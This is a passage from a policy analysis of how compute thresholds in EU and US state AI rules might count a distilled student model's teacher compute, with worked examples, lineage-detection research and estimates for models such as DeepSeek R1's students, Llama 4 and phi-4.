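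Regulating the developer would make inheritance unnecessary for students trained in-house. The developer's total compute, here 5.38 × 10^25 FLOP, includes T once, whether or not T is ever sold. But a company that trained 60 unrelated models with 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP each, the same as S, would also pass 10^25 FLOP without having trained anything powerful. The Michigan bill's requirement of at least one $5 million model would exclude such a company, since each of its models would cost far less.

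The Michigan bill also avoids repeating the risk assessments. The developer would write one safety protocol for all its models and publish a report at least every 90 days. For each type of critical risk, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, the report would assess whichever of the developer's models would pose the most risk without safeguards, "whether deployed or not". That model would probably be T for most risks, and the report would need a new assessment only when a different model became the riskiest. If a student posed a higher risk than anything the developer had already deployed, the developer would also have to explain its decision to release that student. The other students would need no separate explanation. The Illinois amendment is similar but requires a report every 180 days.

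The laws that states have since adopted mix the two approaches. New York's 2026 text requires a large developer to have one safety framework, reviewed yearly, and to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model it deploys. If T had taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP and New York used full inheritance, ten students would require one framework and ten reports. The Act lets a developer publish this information as part of a larger document, so one document might cover several students released together. Illinois also requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so ten more students would give the auditor more to examine but would not lead to ten more audits.

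Regulating a family would avoid the problem of 60 unrelated models, but it requires a definition of a family. If sharing a teacher is enough, a student with teachers from two companies belongs to two families, and the companies may not know about each other's involvement. If the definition requires shared weights, S is not in T's family.

None of these remedies works well when the ten students belong to ten outside firms that paid for T's replies. Each firm has used at most 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, including the compute for generating T's replies, so adding up compute by developer would miss them all. Full inheritance would catch them, but it would require ten notifications from firms that probably don't know how much compute T's training used. Separate notifications would still have some use, because each firm chose its own prompts and other data, and T's developer cannot test models it has never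 seen.

An EU rule for outside firms that modify an existing model could reduce the paperwork if extended to students. A firm that changes a model enough to become its provider has to document only the change. A student's developer could likewise describe its own data, training and tests, and refer to the teacher's documentation for the rest. The rule's compute threshold would be harder to apply to students. An outside firm normally becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and S's 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP is less than 1% of T's.

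## What happens over several generations of models?

Under full inheritance, a model's count is its own training compute plus its teacher's total, so the count can't fall from one generation to the next, however small the models become. If a model descends from the same ancestor through two teachers, the formula counts that ancestor's compute more than once. This inflates the model's own count and can push it over a threshold.

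### Down a chain

Suppose S teaches a smaller model, U, which has 10^9 parameters. Like S, U trains on 10^13 tokens, a tenth of them generated by its teacher. Training U takes 6 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and S uses another 6 × 10^21 to generate the text, for a total of about 7 × 10^22. U then teaches V, which has 3 × 10^8 parameters, in the same way.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Own and generation compute (FLOP) | Full-inheritance count (FLOP) | Count as a multiple of own and generation compute |
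| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | 10^11 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1 |
| S | 3 × 10^9 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 5.038 × 10^25 | 130 |
| U | 10^9 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 5.045 × 10^25 | 760 |
| V | 3 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^22 | 5.047 × 10^25 | 2,500 |

U's count includes T's whole training run, although T generated none of U's training data. V's own training used a fifth of the compute at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose, but its count is five times the threshold for presumed systemic risk. If the chain went on forever, with each model about a third the size of its teacher, the count would level off just below 5.05 × 10^25.

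Ability probably falls along the chain as the counted compute rises. If the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted held at every link, V's loss would be T's loss plus three amounts, one for imperfect imitation at each link. Students sometimes outdo their teachers, but in the clearest cases reported by Lu and Liu and by Bao and colleagues, the student was at least as large as the teacher. Every student in this chain is smaller than its teacher.

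### Two routes to the same ancestor

Now suppose T teaches both S and X, a second student of the same design, and each of them writes half of the 10^12 model-written tokens for a small model, W. W is the same size as U and takes the same 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP to make. The inheritance formula gives:

count(W) = 6.6 × 10^22 + 5.038 × 10^25 + 5.038 × 10^25 ≈ 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP

If the American states adopted full inheritance, W would be a frontier model, but T and W's two teachers would not be. The only large computation behind W is T's training, which happened once.

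Once-only counting corrects this. Let A(M) be the set of all training runs and generation runs behind a model M, including M's own, and let c(r) be the compute used in run r. Then:

count(M) = Σ c(r), summed over every run r in A(M)

Each run appears in the set only once, however many routes lead from it to M. For W, the total is 5 × 10^25 for T, 7.6 × 10^23 for S and X together, and 6.6 × 10^22 for W itself, or about 5.08 × 10^25 FLOP. Self-distillation no longer needs its own exception, because a model's earlier training is already in its set.

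The two methods agree on a simple chain. Repeated counting in effect multiplies each run's compute by the number of routes from that run to the model. Suppose T teaches two students, which together teach both models in the next generation, and so on. The number of routes doubles with each generation after the first, so a model in the sixth generation would count T's run 32 times. Its count would be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, above the 10^27 limit Aguirre uses as an example, although all the models together used only about 5.1 × 10^25.

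When a developer merges several models that started from the same base, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base's training compute once and adding the compute used to specialise each model. The European Commission tells developers to include the compute used to train any weights they combine, but gives no rule for models that share a base.

### DeepSeek's family

Real families can be more tangled than these examples. DeepSeek made its best-known models in roughly this order:

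1. DeepSeek pre-trained a model called V3-Base. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), it used 14.8 trillion tokens.
2. The company built an early, internal version of R1, presumably from V3-Base, which was the starting point for the published R1.
3. It trained expert models for areas such as code and mathematics on ordinary answers and on the internal R1's answers, then improved them by reinforcement learning.
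4. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the experts' best outputs to make V3. For subjects such as creative writing, an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers and people checked them.
5. It made the published R1 from V3-Base, mainly by reinforcement learning.
6. It trained the Qwen and Llama students on R1's outputs.

The third and fourth steps come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). They mean that V3 learned its reasoning partly from models that had learned from R1, so its post-training already included two generations of distillation.

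An early R1 helped to make V3, and V3 also helped to make the final R1. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company trained a reward model to score the helpfulness of R1's answers. V3 judged pairs of answers, four times per pair, and DeepSeek trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

If a rule treats a judge as a teacher, the inheritance formula contradicts itself when applied to model names. V3's count would be a plus R1's count, and R1's count would be b plus V3's count, so V3's count would equal itself plus a + b, which is impossible. The problem disappears if the rule counts dated runs instead of names, because the R1 that taught V3 and the R1 that V3 helped to train came from different runs.

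A rough calculation shows how much the counting method could matter here. It assumes that pre-training V3-Base took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and that reinforcement learning took 6 × 10^23 FLOP each for the early R1 and the published one. V2.5 uses 21 billion parameters per token. If it had trained on as many tokens as V3, which is probably too many, it would have taken about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The calculation leaves out the expert models and all generation compute.

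| Model | Once-only counting (FLOP) | Repeated counting (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3 | 5.4 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Published R1, with V3 as a teacher | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.18 × 10^25 |

Repeated counting puts R1 above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold because it adds V3-Base's training compute three times: as the starting point for R1, for V3, and for the early R1 that taught V3. Counting each model's compute once leaves R1 well below the threshold.

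In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined twelve public models that groups outside the company had made by further training two of R1's Qwen students. Two of the twelve were trained on more of R1's text, so R1 influenced them through both their parent's weights and the new data. Repeated counting would include R1's total training compute twice for those two models and once for the other ten, which had no further training on R1's text.

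### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lets uploaders name the model they started from, so researchers can use its records to draw family trees of models. Most of the links are fine-tunes, quantised copies, merges, or adapters, which are small modules trained on top of an unchanged model. All of these reuse another model's weights, and the EU already counts the compute used to train reused weights, so the trees show how far back an inherited count can go.

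Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One family they use as an example descends from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct children, and only two of those had children of their own. The family contains no merges, so each model has a single route back to the original, and both counting methods give the same answer.

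Merges are less common, but they join model families. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds a network of 685,139 models from records up to February 2026. About 2% of them (14,455) are merges. The largest connected group contains 299,490 models, 44% of the network, and includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, which are separate starting points.

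That group has 324,020 links, about 24,500 more than the 299,489 needed to connect the same models in a family tree where each had one parent. Some of these extra links don't affect a count. For example, merging the same two unrelated models twice creates an extra link, but neither merged model has two routes to the same ancestor. Many of the others probably do create a second route, and counting the ancestor once per route would then overstate the totals of the merged model and everything descended from it.

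Records of model ancestry are uncertain. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports 3.02 million links among 1.86 million models in July 2025, more than four times as many links as Wei and colleagues kept from a larger collection made seven months later. Wei and colleagues removed empty records, models listed as their own parents and links of unclear type, which may explain part of the gap. A regulator could find quite different ancestors for the same model depending on which cleaned-up list it used.

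None of these trees shows how many generations of distillation lie behind a typical model. The annotation instructions for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for instance, define a model as derived only if it took another model's weights. By that definition, the Qwen models distilled from R1 descend from other Qwen models and not from R1.

### Model-written text on the web

In deliberate distillation, at least one person knows which model was the teacher, but often nobody knows which models wrote text found on the web. People post chatbot replies as forum answers, product reviews, articles and code, and developers later collect those pages as training data. If a developer gathers 10^13 tokens and only one in a million came from a model, the data still contains 10 million model-written tokens, perhaps from thousands of replies by many different models. If the rule has no minimum, each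 of those models counts as a teacher, and the new model's total includes the full training compute of all of them and their ancestors.

Almost every new language model would therefore descend from some teacher, even if its developer had never used one. The counts would also grow quickly. Suppose each generation has ten popular chatbots, each takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and each trains on web text that includes replies from all ten chatbots in the previous generation. The compute used to generate the replies is small enough to ignore.

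| Generation | One chatbot's count, repeated counting (FLOP) | One chatbot's count, once-only counting (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Second | 5.5 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^26 |
| Third | 5.55 × 10^27 | 1.05 × 10^27 |
| Fourth | 5.56 × 10^28 | 1.55 × 10^27 |

The 40 training runs took 2 × 10^27 FLOP in total. Repeated counting gives a single fourth-generation chatbot about 28 times that amount. Once-only counting can't exceed the compute that developers actually used, but a hobbyist's small model trained on web text from the fourth generation would inherit all 40 runs. Its count would be 2 × 10^27 FLOP, higher than the chatbots' own counts. Nearly every new model would get about the same very large count, so the rule would be useless as a filter.

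Better detection is unlikely to solve this soon. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to audit a dataset for model-written text and then work out which model wrote it.

### Where could the count stop?

A practical rule has to cut off the chain of models somewhere. The table shows U's count under several possible cut-offs. Without a cut-off, the count is 5.045 × 10^25 FLOP. The 5% figure is only for illustration.

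| Cut-off | U's count (FLOP) | How a developer could get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore everything before September 2021 | 5.045 × 10^25 | Hard to avoid, except by using only older data |
| Go back one generation only | 4.5 × 10^23 | Train a cheap model to stand between teacher and student |
| Ignore a teacher that wrote under 5% of its student's tokens | 5.045 × 10^25 | Take a little text from each of many teachers |
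| Ignore an ancestor whose share along the whole chain is under 5% | At most 4.5 × 10^23 | Dilute the teacher's text over several generations |
| Leave out public data, if S's text is public | 6 × 10^22 | Publish the text before training on it |

A fixed cutoff date, as in Dalrymple's proposal, doesn't reduce the count for recent chains of models. A moving cutoff would help more. For example, a rule that ignored every run more than three years old would gradually drop ancestors from the count. However, a developer could wait for a strong teacher to pass the limit and then use its text without counting its compute.

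A rule that counts back a fixed number of generations is easy to explain but also easy to avoid. If the limit is one generation, T's training compute counts toward S but not toward U, which is distilled from S. T's developer could train S, never release it and sell U instead. This would take an extra 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of T's training compute, although U would probably be weaker than a model distilled directly from T. The distillation clause that New York passed in 2025 and then dropped had a limit like this, so it didn't cover a student's own student.

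A minimum share seems the most sensible way to deal with stray web text, but the rule has to specify whether the minimum applies to each link or to the whole chain. If T wrote 10% of S's training tokens, S wrote 10% of U's, and U wrote 10% of V's, every link passes a 5% minimum and T's compute counts toward all three models. If the shares are multiplied along the chain, T's share is only 1% of U and 0.1% of V, so its compute counts toward neither. Multiplying has the advantage that distant ancestors drop out of the count, unless each model learns almost entirely from the one before. Either version would miss students that gain a lot of ability from a small amount of text.

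Under the EU's exclusion of public synthetic data, if S's developer posts S's text online and U trains on it, none of S's or T's compute would count toward U. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would also leave out open resources that developers get for free, partly because the records of where such models and data came from are often inconsistent. They also argue that open resources set a minimum level of ability for everyone, since anyone can already use them without effort.

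They suggest a possible exception for anything a developer has itself released recently, for example within six months before work on the new model began. This would stop a company from publishing a half-finished model or its teacher's text and then immediately using it without counting the compute behind it, though the company could still do so by waiting a little over six months. The exception would also treat companies differently. DeepSeek would have to count R1 toward a student it started developing soon after releasing R1, while another firm using the same open model wouldn't.

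The simplest workable cut-off for web text is probably to count only text the developer deliberately obtained from a model. But that relies on the developer's account of what it knew, which an inspector would have to check.

### Who could reconstruct the chain?

U's developer knows that U learned from S. It may not know that S had a teacher, and it almost certainly doesn't know how much compute was used to train T. To calculate U's count, it would have to ask S's developer, who would have to ask T's developer. If either refuses or lies, U's developer can't get an accurate figure for the compute further back. If U's developer keeps S secret too, U's reported count could fall from 5.045 × 10^25 FLOP to the 6 × 10^22 FLOP used to train U itself. Pistillo and Villalobos make a similar point about a hidden teacher, but a longer chain has more teachers that could be hidden.

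Once-only counting also needs more information than repeated counting, which lets each developer pass on a single number. To count T's compute only once, W's developer has to find out that S and X both learned from T, so every developer would need to pass on an itemised list of runs. Companies may not want their customers or rivals to see such a list, but a regulator could keep it confidential, give every run an ID number and calculate the totals itself.

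A regulator with incomplete records can still set lower and upper limits on a model's count. W's true count is at least 5.045 × 10^25 FLOP, the total of its own training compute, the generation compute and the larger of its teachers' counts. It is at most 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes both teachers' counts in full. The lower limit is almost exactly right for W, but it would be only about half the true count for a student of two unrelated teachers of equal size.

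#### Missing records and detection

Few chains have complete records, even among open models. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. Wei and colleagues found a valid parent record for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29%. Some of the rest have no parent, but the records don't show which ones.

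Researchers can sometimes recover missing links from the models themselves. *modelDNA* compares small samples of two models' weights, and reviews at least ten earlier papers showing that signs of shared descent survive changes such as fine-tuning, merging and pruning. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes how to rebuild a whole tree of fine-tuned models, but assumes that each model has a single parent and no model is missing. A hidden teacher violates the second assumption. Comparing weights also wouldn't link S to T, since S started from random weights.

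Jang and colleagues look at the text instead. Their method replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three to five of these. It uses the counts to build a profile of each possible teacher, then checks whether the student is unusually close to one of them, allowing for how close the possible teachers are to each other. With lists of ten possible teachers, the method picked R1 for all twelve R1 descendants, on both mathematics and conversation prompts. It also correctly found that the two Qwen models that R1's students started from had not learned from R1.

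In a separate test, the method identified the teachers of 18 of 19 small students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers took the true teacher off the list, it did not identify any other model as the teacher.

These results are good, but they don't prove a model's history. An auditor has to guess which teachers to list, and the method became much less reliable when the list included close relatives of the true teacher. Further training on other text could also hide an earlier teacher, so Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that the developer never used one. They tested students that received more training, but not students of students.

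Under full inheritance, if an auditor confused S with T as the teacher of a new model, the inherited count would change by less than 1%. Confusing two separately trained models from the same company could change it a great deal. Even an auditor who identified the teacher correctly would not know its compute from that alone.

#### Unauthorised distillation

Some developers have a strong reason to hide a teacher, because Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models. Jang and colleagues note that both companies reported attempts in 2026 to collect outputs for that purpose. Anthropic published its account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, in February. These are the companies' allegations, and collecting a model's replies does not prove that a particular released model was trained on them.

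If the allegations are right, full inheritance would work worst where the student's developer gained most from someone else's training, because the developer would have to admit breaking the teacher's terms of use to report the count honestly. The teacher's provider could report suspicious accounts to a regulator, but it can't see what those customers did with the replies.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That might expose an undeclared teacher, though a developer with a better training method would look the same.

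#### Estimates and the 30% margin

Once the ancestors are known, someone still has to estimate the training compute of each one. The Commission's 30% margin is for developers who know their own hardware and data, and it expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. It doesn't ask anyone to estimate the compute used to train a distillation teacher.

Any error in T's figure carries over to S, U and V. If T's 5 × 10^25 FLOP could be wrong by 30%, the true figure is between 3.5 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25. That error wouldn't affect the models' legal status, since the whole range lies between 10^25 and 10^26. If the estimate for T were 8 × 10^25, the range would run from 5.6 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26, and a correction within that range could move the whole family above the American threshold at once.

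Outsiders can estimate training compute fairly closely when a company publishes enough detail. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion parameters per token, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP under the 6PD formula. That is about 13% above the 2.9 × 10^24 estimate in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*. But when Erben and colleagues compared estimates based on chip use with estimates based on model size for 23 training runs, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Two careful estimates of the same run can therefore differ by more than the Commission's margin.

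Training compute is much harder to estimate for closed models. Erben and colleagues mention a report that GPT-4 trained on about 25,000 A100 chips, and say that large training runs usually last two to four months and achieve 20% to 60% of the chips' peak speed. The lowest figures give a total of about 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the highest give about 5 × 10^25. Without better information, an outsider couldn't be sure whether GPT-4 was above the EU's threshold.

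The training compute of newer models is even harder to estimate, because post-training now takes a larger and less predictable share of it. Some independent estimates of closed models depend on guesses about ancestry as well as size. Epoch AI's comparison of o1-high with GPT-4o, for example, assumes that OpenAI developed one from the other. In 2025, when Erben and colleagues wrote their study, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Erben and colleagues based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with people at AI companies.

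## Would nearly every small model cross the thresholds?

If students inherit training compute only from teachers that their developers chose to use, three of the twelve small models in the table below would cross the EU's 10^25 threshold, and none would cross the American 10^26 threshold. If chatbot text picked up incidentally from the web also counts, nearly every recent small model would cross both.

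### Twelve small models and their teachers

The first eight models have a known teacher. The last four come from the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, which gives their size and training compute but not their names or teachers. For DeepSeek's students, own compute includes the pre-training of the Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek started from. All figures are estimates in FLOP and exclude the compute used to run the teachers.

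| Model | Own compute | Teacher | Teacher's count | Full-inheritance count | Highest threshold crossed, without and with inheritance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.0 × 10^24 | Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 10^23, then 10^25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3 × 10^24 | Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 10^23, then 10^25 |
| phi-4 | 8 × 10^23 | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 10^23, then 10^25 |
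| R1's Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10^24 | R1 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 10^23 both ways |
| R1's Qwen student, 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | R1 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 10^23 both ways |
| R1's Llama student, 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | R1 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 both ways |
| R1's Qwen student, 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | R1 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 10^23 both ways |
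| R1's Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | R1 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 10^23 both ways |
| Unnamed, 1 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | Unknown | Unknown | At least 6.5 × 10^23 | 10^23, then unknown |
| Unnamed, 1.7 billion | 3.7 × 10^23 | Unknown | Unknown | At least 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^23, then unknown |
| Unnamed, 600 million | 1.3 × 10^23 | Unknown | Unknown | At least 1.3 × 10^23 | 10^23, then unknown |
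| Unnamed, 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Unknown | Unknown | At least 7.5 × 10^22 | None, then unknown |

Eleven of the twelve models are above 10^23 on their own compute, so counting the teacher's compute hardly matters at that threshold. None is above 10^25 without it.

#### Llama 4

Meta's model card, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, lists 5.0 million H100 hours for pre-training Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. Meta also reports that each chip averaged 390 trillion operations per second while training Behemoth. If the two smaller models ran at the same speed, Scout took 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP and Maverick 3.3 × 10^24, both below 10^25. The 6PD formula gives a lower figure for Scout, 4.1 × 10^24, based on the 17 billion parameters it uses per token and about 40 trillion training tokens, a token count that Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* repeats.

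Epoch AI estimates 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Behemoth and calls the figure preliminary because Meta was still training the model. The estimate looks plausible, since the 32,000 chips Meta used would take about seven weeks to do that much computation at the reported speed.

Scout and Maverick might cross the EU's threshold even without inheritance, since the Commission seems to count the compute used to run a teacher. Epoch AI's estimate and Meta's figure of just over 30 trillion training tokens imply that Behemoth uses about 290 billion parameters per token. Running it on all of Scout's 40 trillion tokens would take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Scout would pass 10^25 once Behemoth had processed about 13% of those tokens. Maverick would pass it once Behemoth had processed about half of Maverick's 22 trillion tokens.

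But Maverick was trained together with Behemoth. Some of Behemoth's passes over the text may have been part of its own training, which the Commission excludes, and the annex has no rule for computation used to train both models.

Scout may also have another ancestor. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports that Meta separately trained the component that handles images, alongside a frozen Llama model. If a model that only guides training in this way counts as a teacher, its training compute is added to Scout's total. If the frozen model was the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Scout's total would be about 9.7 × 10^25, just short of the American threshold.

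#### phi-4

phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. In the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), its developers at Microsoft say that pre-training relied heavily on synthetic data. They also filtered text that people had written, using it both as training data and as seeds from which to generate more. They don't regard synthetic text as a cheap substitute. They argue that it can present a problem in easier steps than ordinary web text does, and that it looks more like the answers the model will later have to write.

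Epoch AI estimates that synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, which adds 2 or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the EU's current method, phi-4's total would therefore be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a ninth of the threshold for presumed systemic risk. Under full inheritance, it would be 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it from GPT-4o's training.

GPT-4o's figure is uncertain because Epoch AI couldn't calculate it from training details and instead estimated it from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, the same method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For example, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, above the EU's threshold, when the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24. If GPT-4o's estimate were wrong by a factor of five, the true figure could be as low as 7.6 × 10^24 or as high as 1.9 × 10^26, so under full inheritance phi-4 could be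 below both the EU and American thresholds or above both.

#### DeepSeek's students

The Qwen2.5-72B figure implies about 18 trillion training tokens. The table assumes that the smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on the same number, and that none of them had a teacher before DeepSeek distilled R1 into them. The Llama figure comes from Epoch AI and is for the smallest model in the Llama 3 family. R1's 6.0 × 10^24 is the once-only count, which includes V3 and its ancestors.

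The 32-billion-parameter student reaches 9.5 × 10^24, so it would cross the 10^25 threshold if the true figure were 6% higher, even though neither R1 nor the original Qwen model is above it. Repeated counting raises R1 to 1.18 × 10^25, and all five students would then cross the threshold.

#### The models without a known teacher

The table can give only a minimum for the unnamed models. The Commission picked them to show how much compute developers typically use for a model of about a billion parameters, so it had no reason to check whether they were distilled from other models. If the 1.7-billion-parameter model had been distilled from GPT-4o, its count would be about a hundred times higher.

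Twelve models are too few to estimate what share of all small models would cross the thresholds, and the sample leaves out small closed models, whose developers publish less. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP because they are small, and that o1 and o3 were above it. If OpenAI distilled the small models from the large ones, counting the large models' full training compute toward the small ones would put all three over the threshold.

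Developers sometimes say they did not use a larger teacher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A similar statement from the developer of a small model would remove most of the uncertainty about how much compute to count toward that model, provided a regulator could check it.

### What decides the answer

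A student normally crosses a threshold if its teacher did, so the answer depends first on how many teachers are above the threshold. Epoch AI lists 33 public models that it thinks took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it can't rule out. By its central estimates, only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, are above 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Opus figure speculative and gives no figure for eight of the 33. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the counts are certainly higher by October 2026.

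Full inheritance would therefore have added many models to the EU's list in 2025 and hardly any to the American ones. That difference won't last. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models (state of the art, highly cited or historically important) above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its projections range from about 10 in the more cautious scenario to about 80 in the more aggressive one. Each of these models could have students, which full inheritance would also put above 10^26.

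If counting the teacher's compute put a student model over 10^26 operations, the student's developer would still have only the lighter duties in the three American states unless it also had more than $500 million in annual revenue. The heavier duties would apply to Microsoft and Meta but not to a university lab.

#### Open teachers

Whether open models count as teachers makes no difference to the table, because R1 is below 10^25 FLOP and the other two teachers were not open models. It would make a difference for students of Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and which anyone can download and use to generate training text. If open teachers count, a model that a university distilled from it could be above the EU's threshold. If they don't, the university would count only the compute it used for training and perhaps for generating the text.

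The Commission has tried before to keep research models out of scope. It explains in the guidelines that it raised the threshold for general-purpose models from the draft's figure because several of its example models came from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative. Counting an open teacher's training compute toward the models distilled from it could bring similar developers under much heavier duties.

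#### Rewritten text

A developer can also use a model to rewrite what people have written. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mix of 20 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of which were generated by the data company DatologyAI. About 6.5 trillion of those were rephrased web text, 1 trillion were in other languages and 0.8 trillion were computer code. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens drawn from the mix, so models had written roughly two-fifths of its data. Trinity Large isn't a small model, but developers of small ones could use the same method.

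A model that only rewords a web page probably passes on less ability than one that solves a problem and shows its reasoning, but the inheritance formula counts the full training compute of both. Trinity Large's total would depend mostly on which model did the rewording. A small open model might add very little, while GPT-4o would add 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

#### Web text

Stray model output in web data has the largest effect. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so any model trained on later web pages would probably be above the EU's threshold. Adding GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 × 10^25), GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25), Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10^25) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 × 10^25) brings the total to 1.13 × 10^26. All five were public by the middle of 2024, so even a hobbyist's tiny model would count as a frontier model under the American definition if it were trained on web pages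 collected after that.

### A lenient rule and a strict one

The table applies three versions of full inheritance to the twelve models, all with once-only counting. The unnamed models count as having no teacher unless web text is included.

| Version | Teachers that count | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | Closed models whose outputs the developer deliberately used | 3 | 0 |
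| Middle | The same, plus open models | 3 | 0 |
| Strict | Any model with text in the training data, including web pages | Up to 12 | Up to 12 |

The strict figures assume that every model's data includes web pages from mid-2024 or later. That is unlikely for some of the older models, but pages from 2023 would be enough to take them past 10^25.

Crossing 10^25 would not always have a legal effect in the EU, because the presumption of systemic risk applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission uses a model's own compute to decide whether it is general-purpose, so the 3.8-billion-parameter model, at 7.5 × 10^22, would normally fall outside even the strict rule. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess would also fall outside it, however much compute it inherited, because the Commission doesn't regard such narrow models as general-purpose. The American definition covers foundation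 models and has no separate lower compute threshold, so the strict rule could cover more models there.

### How many models would that be?

Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. If nearly all of them had inherited enough compute from their teachers to pass 10^25 FLOP, the number presumed to pose systemic risk would have risen from between 33 and 55 to about 324, a six- to tenfold increase. Some of the 324 are probably too narrow to count, and others may have trained on data from before 2023, so that total is close to the maximum for that date.

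The lenient version is harder to estimate because nobody has counted the student models. Behemoth had two and R1 had at least five. If each of Epoch AI's 33 models had two to five students that count as separate models, there would be 99 to 198 teachers and students in total. Many of the 33 may have had none.

The number of models above 10^25 is growing anyway. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues forecast the number on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their confidence intervals range from 25 to 2,007 models across those dates, which is too wide to plan with. Even so, a strict rule could have given the EU about as many models above 10^25 in 2025 as the higher end of the 2028 forecast.

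### What the threshold is for

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. They argue that the EU's threshold of 10^25 already covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They suggest raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. None of the twelve small models would cross 10^26 under the lenient or middle version, so the higher threshold would remove most of the effect of inheritance, at least for students of teachers from 2024 and 2025.

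They also discuss a threshold that moves with the largest known training run, for example one-tenth of it. With Grok-3 as the largest run, that would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six of the models on Epoch AI's list have estimates above that, and the eight without estimates might be above it too, so the total would be between 6 and 14. Under full inheritance, Scout and Maverick would join them. Both are far weaker candidates than Behemoth for a list of the most advanced models, and they would be on it only because Behemoth's training compute counted toward theirs.

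Whether this is a mistake depends largely on a question Erben and colleagues raise: does a regulator want to see each new level of ability when it first appears, or examine every model that has reached that level? In the first case, students add little, because the regulator learns more from the teacher (unless the developer hides it). In the second, a capable student should be on the list even if better models already exist.

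#### The case for catching many models

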